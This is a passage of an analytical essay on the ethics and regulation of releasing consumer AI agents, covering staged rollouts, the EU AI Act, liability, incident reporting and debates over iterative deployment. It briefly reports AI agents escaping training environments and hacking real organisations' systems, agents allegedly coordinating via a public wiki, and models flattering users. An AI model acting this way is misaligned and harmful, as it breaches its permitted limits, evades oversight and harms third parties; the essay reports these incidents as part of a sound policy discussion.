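None of the launches described above came with a published threshold for halting the release. Anthropic's stated goal for its browser agent included no figure. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Tencent have not disclosed whether they had internal thresholds for their agents. The general safety frameworks that Staufer and colleagues counted do not make up for this, since the leading AI companies' safety reports concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. A user's stop button does not replace a threshold either, because it halts one agent while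 the release continues.

Companies have some reason to hesitate to set a public threshold. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and developers set acceptable failure rates project by project. A public threshold could therefore be arbitrary. It could also reward a company for not measuring harm, because unmeasured harm would not count toward the threshold. Having someone outside the company draw and check the sample would reduce that problem.

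The closest legal requirement is Article 60 of the EU AI Act, under which companies must give the authorities a plan describing the aims, methods, scope and monitoring of a real-world test. This applies only to high-risk systems.

### Independent review before a release grows

An independent reviewer needs access to the results of the current stage and the power to delay the next one. Several companies have arranged the access. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier, outside firms tested the texting function of Dots, and Meta invited researchers to look for flaws in Muse before launch. The companies have not disclosed whether any of these reviewers could have postponed a release.

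Article 60 shows what a binding review might look like. Before testing a high-risk system on people outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test programme), a company must send its plan to the national authority and wait for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test may normally begin. The company must also register the test, which may last six months, with a possible extension of another six. This route was limited to sensitive uses until the July amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), and now also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

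The Act treats such a test as happening before a product goes on the market. A staged rollout tests and releases the product at the same time, because the first thousand subscribers are both customers and test subjects. A high-risk agent would have to meet the full requirements or go through an approved test before reaching them, but an ordinary agent doesn't have to do either.

A 30-day review need not delay a release for long. Anthropic waited 90 days between its browser pilot and the release to all Max subscribers, OpenAI took nine weeks to bring Dots from Pro to Plus, and Google took five weeks to make Gemini's task mode free. The review would have delayed Google the most, because its gap was the shortest and the reviewer would first have needed some weeks of results. A reviewer could look only at large increases in the audience and at new powers that are hard to undo, since reviewing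 every update would be impractical for software that changes weekly.

China requires approval before many public AI services launch, but American companies need no such approval at home. Under Chinese measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Systems not offered to the public are exempt.

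But the Chinese assessment mainly concerns the content a model generates. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as banned political content, discrimination and invasion of privacy. A model could pass and still email a tax return to the wrong person. The assessment also serves censorship, and a Chinese regulator would not be the democratically legitimised body that van de Poel demands. Tencent has not said whether the approval process contributed to Xiaowei's delay.

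### People who never signed up

Agents can affect people and businesses that, unlike the user, have not accepted any terms, such as the user's sister, whose Signal message the agent reads, or a shop that receives a mistaken order. Van de Poel's conditions on containing risk and sharing hazards fairly apply to them too.

The company may not notice these burdens. Suppose 25,000 users a day ask their agents to book a table, and each agent phones five restaurants before choosing one. The company records 25,000 successful bookings. It also records 100,000 calls that led to nothing, which at two minutes each take up more than 3,300 hours of restaurant staff's time every day.

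Outsiders can protect themselves better if they know they are dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published stable technical identifiers that let a website recognise the agent, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let a website verify where they came from.

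Companies have reasons not to identify their agents. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, compares its software to a human assistant, who may visit a shop for an employer without announcing it. But a human assistant cannot visit thousands of shops at once, as software can. Identification also lets a website block agents altogether, perhaps to favour its own, or show them a trap that human visitors never see. Amazon has sued Perplexity, so courts may settle part of the question before lawmakers do.

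EU law gives outsiders some protection. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This rule would cover an agent that phones a restaurant in Paris, but may not cover one that fills in a form on the restaurant's website. EU data protection law also applies to a company that processes the sister's message, even though her sibling is using the agent for private purposes.

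*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that a company begin its legal work by listing everything the agent does outside its own software, along with the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list would at least include affected third parties such as restaurants. The makers of the recent consumer agents have not disclosed whether they keep one.

### Public reporting of incidents

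A useful public report would describe what the agent did, how many people it affected, how long the fault lasted and how many tasks the agent performed in that time, so that readers could calculate a failure rate. It would also count near misses, such as a misdirected email that a user caught in the outbox.

Van de Poel asks for monitoring but not for publication. The Declaration of Helsinki requires medical researchers to register their studies in a public database and publish their results, and he found no equivalent for technology. This is a serious omission for consumer agents, because publication could help companies avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

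Companies publish some accounts of failures, such as OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, but they do so voluntarily. Much of what the public knows about Muse's mistakes came from leaked posts. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. The other 22 may have had fewer problems or received less attention from researchers.

The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their life, and to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Latvijas Banka gives the same starting dates for incident reports as for the other high-risk duties, December 2027 and August 2028. The reports go to the authorities, not to the public. According to Orrick, the AI Office will usually receive them when an agent's maker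 also built the model.

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty applies whatever the model is used for, so it could cover a failure in a consumer agent even if the agent is not high-risk. An ordinary mistake, such as a duplicate order, would not be serious enough.

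The Commission may have received such a report in September 2026. Anantam IAS's *EU AI Act* (2026), an exam-preparation page that cites the newspaper The Hindu, says the Commission was examining a report about experimental agents that had allegedly used a publicly editable German programming wiki to coordinate their work on test tasks. The account is unverified, the source is weak, and the Commission had made no finding.

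Data protection law is more useful for the harm consumers are most likely to suffer. If a company's own fault leaks one user's bank balance to another, EU rules generally give the company 72 hours to tell the regulator, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The company would not have to report an invented balance under this rule, because that is not a leak.

### Compensation for harm

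An agent's maker often cannot reverse a harmful action, and in that case van de Poel's last condition requires it to compensate for the harm. Muse's free returns cover small mistakes, such as ordering the wrong dishwasher filter. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Tencent have not disclosed whether they have set aside money for more serious harm by their agents.

A company can write terms that make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. Under US laws on electronic contracts, a purchase can bind a person even if software made it and nobody checked it. Federal rules limit what consumers lose through unauthorised bank transfers, but they generally don't protect someone who gave another person access to the account. If courts treat an agent like that other person, the user may bear the cost of its mistakes.

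The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such terms less effective. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms, and a warning or "research preview" label does not make a defective product safe in law. People harmed by someone else's agent can also claim, even if they are not customers.

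The directive covers only some kinds of loss, however:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Turns off the heating in winter, and a pipe bursts | Yes, as damage to property |
| Permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| Causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a self-employed user's business files | No, because the data served a professional purpose |
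| Buys the wrong plane ticket | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends a tax return to the wrong person | Not by itself, though data protection law may allow a claim |

The directive leaves out two of the most likely harms, wasted money and lost privacy. In the cases it covers, the injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order the company to hand over evidence such as the agent's logs, and can presume a defect if it refuses. But they can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault. A company might argue that the user approved the action, though people often approve prompts by reflex.

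The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Muse appeared in the German, French and Italian app stores on 7 December, so its first version there falls under the older rules of 1985, which don't clearly cover software. Public sources do not suggest that Meta chose the date for this reason. The advantage may not last, because if an update substantially modifies Muse, the result legally counts as a new product from the date of the update.

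In the United States, some of the pressure comes from state governments, and several sued OpenAI in October 2026. A state could also sue a company that advertises an agent as secure while knowing it has serious flaws. A state that wins may obtain penalties or product changes, but the people harmed may receive no money from the case and may have to sue for themselves.

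## Is it right to test an unfinished agent on the public?

A company can legally release an ordinary consumer agent that still makes serious mistakes, so whether to do so is largely a moral decision. OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system early, watches how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and then releases the next one.

### What only real use can reveal

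OpenAI used the phrase "iterative deployment" when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a laboratory can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so it should release the system gradually, with safeguards, to more and more people.

He now makes the argument more strongly. At the DealBook conference on 18 November 2026, he said that facing reality is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe, according to a New York Times report relayed by 凤凰网.

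There is good evidence that real use reveals things laboratory tests can't. After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. No test designed before launch could have measured a habit that people developed afterwards. The same is probably true of agents, since nobody knows which chores people will hand over to an agent until they have one.

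But this argument shows only that a company has to try its agent on real users at some point. It doesn't show that the first trial should be a mass launch, or that the company will recognise problems when they appear. OpenAI's own testers had felt that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update before its public release.

Altman's examples also include harm to people who had not agreed to take part. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and he described these incidents as part of the learning process. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that the models behind two such hacks had escaped from training environments. OpenAI did learn from contact with the real world in these cases, but neither it nor the victims had chosen that contact.

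### Does learning take millions of users?

Altman told Ortiz that releasing Dots to a limited group first would help OpenAI learn how people use them. His account implies that a company can learn a good deal from a small release.

Expanding a release yields less and less new information about common faults. If an agent does serious harm in one task out of 10,000, a million tasks (20 from each of 50,000 users) will include about 100 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A hundred million tasks will include about 10,000 harmful ones and narrow the estimate to within about 2%. The larger release would cause about 9,900 more harmful tasks, and the added precision would rarely change the company's decision.

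Some lessons need many users, such as how an agent copes with harms too rare to show up in a pilot or with criminals who wait until an attack is profitable. But a company can often find a substitute, such as paying people to attack the agent or giving it to whole groups of friends to see how their agents interact.

Other companies' reactions to a wide release are harder to reproduce in a small pilot. Apple, for example, might not have given Mac users more control over agents if Muse had been a pilot with 50,000 users.

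So the learning argument is much stronger for releasing an agent to tens of thousands of early users than to millions. A company that wants a larger release for this reason should be able to say what it expects to learn from the extra users.

### Time for society to adapt

A second defence of early release is that people adjust better to a series of small changes than to one large shock. If companies kept their agents secret for five years and then released something far more capable, banks, shops and courts would have to adapt all at once.

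In an interview published in Chinese by 凤凰网 (*OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录*, 2026), Altman said that in 2023 he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly, and that he now thinks he was wrong about the speed. People keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in familiar ways. He is partly glad of this inertia because it makes a huge transition slower and smoother.

Many launches aren't gradual, which weakens this defence. Meta opened Muse to every adult in the United States at once, and Google went from paying subscribers to a potential audience of hundreds of millions in five weeks. The slowness that Altman welcomes comes from customers, so a company can't take credit for it.

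Slow adoption also protects only those who can choose whether to deal with agents. A restaurant may wait two years to use an agent itself, but agents will start calling it as soon as its customers have them.

### What a delay costs

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a leading advocate of slowing down, but he also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every month of delay would mean many more deaths.

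A consumer agent can matter a great deal to some people, even if it is unlikely to cure anyone. Someone who is blind, or whose hands shake too much to use a mouse, may rely on relatives to fill in forms, and delaying the agent's release by a year would mean another year of asking them for help.

Delaying an agent's release deprives most users of a small convenience, which can be weighed against the harm the delay prevents. Suppose an agent would save each of 10 million people ten minutes a week. If the company holds it back for four weeks, they lose about 6.7 million hours in total. If the company uses that time to repair a fault that would have harmed 20,000 people, users give up about 333 hours for each person spared. That is very hard to justify if the harm is a mistaken order for a second dishwasher filter, but much easier if it is a leaked medical record. If the company repairs nothing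 in those four weeks, the delay only postpones the harm.

A company can also avoid part of the harm by giving early access to people with disabilities who want the agent and understand the risks, rather than to subscribers on the most expensive plan.

Amodei also said at a conference in September that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI models could provide even without further improvement. This weakens the case for rushing out more powerful models. It doesn't count against consumer agents, because they are one way to get more value from existing models.

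### Do companies already have enough reason to be careful?

A week after Muse's launch, Mark Zuckerberg argued in a social media post that AI companies don't need an industry-wide slowdown to make them careful (Zuckerberg, 2026). He said that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so a company that neglects this will fall behind, and that companies face large legal claims if their models cause harm.

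He added that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes a similar view. He said at the same conference as Amodei that companies should pause if they notice a product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

A delay of several months is evidence for Zuckerberg's argument, because Meta gave up months of growth in a new market. It also fits an anonymous Meta employee's account of the security teams' last weeks before launch. Meta may have postponed the launch earlier in the year, then refused to postpone it again when engineers found more flaws in August.

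The argument that customers will abandon a harmful agent works best when they can see the harm. People will stop using an agent that keeps ordering the wrong filter, but they may keep one that flatters them, or one that quietly reads a relative's messages and sends useful reminders.

Market pressure protects bystanders even less than it protects customers. Zuckerberg wrote that people won't use agents "that are misaligned with them", but an agent can be aligned with its user and still harm someone else. If an agent removes a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its user, the user has no reason to switch to another product.

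Legal liability could fill this gap if every victim claimed compensation. Suppose a fault costs 10,000 people $1,000 each, or $10 million in total, and the company could have prevented it with $2 million of extra testing. If only 500 people claim successfully, the company pays $500,000. Skipping the tests saves the company $1.5 million and leaves the other victims with $9.5 million in losses. Paul reports that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions, which may discourage some of them from claiming.

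Amodei wants to keep companies liable but rejects the idea that liability alone is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him on this and agrees, writing that the incentives "do not line up".

Investors don't always punish caution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced a delay in November. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and Anthropic was postponing the training of a future model, not withdrawing a product from its customers.

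### Objecting to the test but not to the launch

Some of the anger at "experiments on the public" may be misdirected. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested how people react when an organisation compares two policies instead of simply choosing one.

In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director put up posters, and others read that the director gave out badges with the same reminder. A third group read that the director ran an experiment that randomly determined whether a patient's doctor used a poster or a badge. Each participant then rated the decision they read about.

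Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants from three populations, covering nine areas of life. People often approved of giving either of two untested policies to everyone, but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better.

If people judge agents the same way, a company that gives everyone an untested update will face less criticism than one that first compares it with the old version on a random sample. Yet the comparison exposes fewer people to a bad update and is more likely to show that the update is bad. Meyer told the magazine Nautilus that she wanted decisions to rest on evidence rather than the intuitions of people who "happen to become CEO of a company".

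In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) say they think people's apparent aversion to experiments is mostly a statistical illusion. Suppose 30% of people object to an agent that sends emails without asking, and a different 30% object to one that asks before every email. Either version alone would offend 30% of the public, but a test of both would offend 60%, even if nobody minded experiments as such. Dietvorst and his colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare each person's rating of the experiment with the same person's rating of whichever version they like less.

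The original participants had each rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how the same person would have rated both policies. They asked 99 new people to rate both, measured how closely the two ratings correlated, and used that correlation to pair up the original ratings. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment scored 3.48 on average and the less popular policy 3.44, so the aversion to the experiment disappeared.

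They had other objections to the remaining two scenarios. In the hospital story, for example, only the director who runs the experiment is shown to know of two ways to save lives and to withhold one from each patient for no stated reason, and readers may have objected to that.

Meyer's team replied with five new studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment, and still found the effect (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*). This answers the statistical criticism, but Dietvorst and colleagues had warned that such a design wouldn't fix the problems they saw in the stories.

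In 2023 another team reproduced experiment aversion with one of the original scenarios but not in six variations, and concluded that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the variations changed many details at once, so nobody can tell which changes mattered. People seem to dislike some experiments more than the policies they compare, but it isn't clear how common this is, and these studies did not cover AI agents.

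The finding is also a good reply only to people who would accept an update for everyone but object to testing it on half the users. Someone who thinks an agent is too faulty for anyone to use can consistently object to both the full release and the test.

### Who gains and who carries the risk

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He was talking about superintelligent AI, but people make the same complaint about ordinary agents. Meta hopes to earn billions of dollars from AI, and Muse is central to that plan. If Muse sends a tax return to the wrong person, the user loses privacy while Meta keeps its revenue. A relative whose messages the agent reads can lose privacy too, without getting the convenience of an assistant.

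Defenders can reply that users gain too, often without paying, and that every new product carries some risk for its first buyers. If the objection is that some people gain while others lose, the company could compensate those who lose instead of keeping the product from everyone.

This is a good answer for a user who understood the risk and suffers a loss that money can repair. It fails for a leaked secret, and it remains hypothetical while no company is known to have a fund to pay for serious harm. It also leaves out people who were never asked whether they wanted to take part. A company could pay a restaurant for the time its staff spend talking to agents, but it would first have to admit that this time is a cost.

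### One fault, millions of people

Human assistants also make mistakes, and a careful agent may make fewer. But millions of agents share one model and the same tools, so they can all fail on the same day.

If 10 million human assistants each have a one in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, independently of one another, they will together make about 1,000 mistakes a day, rarely many more or fewer. Now suppose 10 million copies of one agent replace them, with a single shared fault that occurs on one day in 10,000 and affects every user. The average is still 1,000 mistakes a day, but all 10 million happen on the same day, after years without any.

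Banks, courts and customer support desks can deal with 1,000 mistakes a day, but if a shared fault caused 10 million in a day, many victims would wait months for help or never get it. Two products with the same average error rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on how many of their mistakes happen at once.

A shared model does have an advantage over human assistants, because one repair corrects every copy of the agent. If one of 10 million human assistants learns not to guess between two Marias, the others don't learn it. Over several years, this advantage could make agents much safer than people. It also favours a staged rollout, in which the company can find a shared fault while it affects 100,000 people and repair it before releasing the agent to everyone.

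### How one launch becomes a reason for the next

The launches of Muse and Dots and the free release of Google's agent all came within ten weeks, but the timing doesn't prove that the companies rushed because of one another. Large products take months to build, and Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman believes safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. However, Anthropic had already cited the arrival of other browser agents in 2025 as a reason to work urgently on its own agent.

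Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He was writing about training models, but a company may lose even more by releasing a consumer agent late, because people who have already connected their mail and saved their passwords with one agent have less reason to try another.

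The remedy for this pressure depends on how a company would behave if its rivals agreed to wait. Suppose two companies each want six more weeks to repair their agents. If each would rather wait if the other does too, a credible public promise may be enough. If each would use the other's delay to win customers, promises won't hold, and only a rule that binds both will stop them. Outsiders can't easily tell which case applies, and even executives may not know how their competitors would behave.

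Amodei hopes to change companies' incentives through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company gains recruits and customers by adopting a safer practice, leading others to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it.

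He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards powerful AI and to adopt safety standards he considers far too low.

Competition can also be defended on its merits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argues that it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If only one company offered an agent, a user who disliked how it handled private messages would have no alternative. And companies don't always follow their rivals. Tencent let its target date for Xiaowei pass and kept the assistant in a limited test while Meta, OpenAI and Google were expanding.

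### Collingridge's dilemma

A company may struggle to keep a promise to its critics that it will withdraw an agent that proves harmful, because by the time the harm is clear, too many people may depend on the agent. David Collingridge set out this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

This dependence could grow in stages. A user might first let the agent watch her bills, then stop tracking them herself. Shops might redesign their checkouts for agents. A clinic might notice that most bookings now come from software and close its phone line. By then, switching off the agent would cause missed payments and appointments, and some of the people affected would never have used it.

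Users can become attached to a model, sometimes within days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, even though earlier versions of it had flattered users too much. In 2026, Anthropic's customers complained about losing Fable 5 after only three days of access.

Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than rejecting new technology until society knows all its effects. An agent that runs on its maker's servers partly meets this standard, because the maker can switch it off in hours. How easily a release can be reversed also depends on what users and businesses have given up in the meantime.

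A company could therefore offer an early version as a trial with an end date, after which the agent stops unless the company decides to continue based on the evidence. It could also keep a simple list of the bills, bookings and accounts the agent has taken over, so that users can take them back. Both measures would give the company more time to learn before withdrawing the agent becomes painful, though neither would remove the dilemma.

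### The choice to hold a system back

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. The pause will last until the company improves the classifiers that detect misuse, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

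These decisions concern models, which Anthropic also sells to programmers and businesses, but they show that a company can name a safeguard, judge that it falls short and keep a finished product off the market. Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development altogether, because he thinks stopping would give up great benefits and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes the risks can become very small if companies go slowly enough to make the right choices.

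In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' strongest models were too dangerous to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some were debating whether such models should stay internal permanently. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic has a point, because employees still use internal models for work, and those models may have access to code, computers and the internet. CyberScoop recalls a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Keeping a model secret also prevents outsiders from looking for its flaws. Anthropic's partial answer is to give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit research group METR, the same kind of access to its models as employees have.

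The remark applies much less to the everyday harms of a consumer agent. An agent that only employees use can't send a customer's tax return to the wrong person or give a customer a made-up bank balance. For harms like these, keeping the agent inside the company protects the public, and the main drawback is the delay.

Some critics want far more than a pause of a few weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Superintelligent AI poses a different danger from a limited shopping agent, so someone could agree with Lifland and still think the shopping agent is ready for customers today.

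### Preparing everyone else

One company's restraint achieves little if people can get a similar system elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want several layers of defence. They call resilience the most neglected layer, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

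For consumer agents, this could mean a bank that lets customers cancel an unusual transfer within a day, or a phone that requires separate permission before an agent can read notifications. Unlike anything Meta or OpenAI can do to its own product, these protections also work against a badly made agent, or one like OpenClaw that no company can switch off.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that slowing down can buy valuable time but becomes an obstacle when people treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A defender of driverless cars can compare the cars' accidents per mile with those of human drivers, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for an agent that sends email.

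Relying on resilience is difficult if, as they think, institutions change more slowly than AI does. An agent can then reach millions of people on its first day, while the bank needs a year to build its cancellation button. The bank also pays for the button, although the agent's maker created the need for it. The value of better defences is a strong reason to start building them now, but it doesn't settle what a company may do before they exist.

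### Disagreements about facts and about values

Zuckerberg and Amodei both say they want safe products. They disagree about whether customers and lawsuits are enough to produce them, which is largely a question of fact. Several of the other disputes also depend on facts that somebody could find out:

| Disputed fact | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How often agents do serious harm | Outside checks on a random sample of tasks |
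| Whether millions of users reveal more than thousands | The number of users a product had when each serious fault first came to light |
| Whether customers punish unsafe agents | Departures after a harmful mistake, including mistakes that users learn of only when the company tells them |
| Whether competition shortens testing | Internal launch dates before and after a rival's announcement |
| How quickly people come to depend on an agent | What users can still do for themselves after several months |

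Companies already hold much of this evidence. Meta, for example, could count how many of Muse's recorded faults appeared only after the first 50,000 users. The case for a mass launch as a way to learn would be much weaker if almost none did, but critics would have to take it more seriously if most of the worst faults did.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. An agent might save 10 million people 40 minutes each in its first month but also send 100 people's tax returns to strangers. One person adds up the hours and finds the release clearly worthwhile. Another thinks no amount of saved time, spread thinly over millions of people, can justify exposing someone's finances.

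They might also disagree about consent. The first person may think a harm matters equally whether it falls on a user or a bystander. The second may accept a risk to users who signed up but reject a much smaller risk to a user's sister, whose private messages the agent reads.

A third disagreement is about who has to prove their case, since nobody can be sure before a launch how much harm an agent will do. People who value the freedom to try new things would let the company launch unless critics can show that the danger is serious, while people who worry more about those who can't refuse would expect the company to show first that the danger is small.
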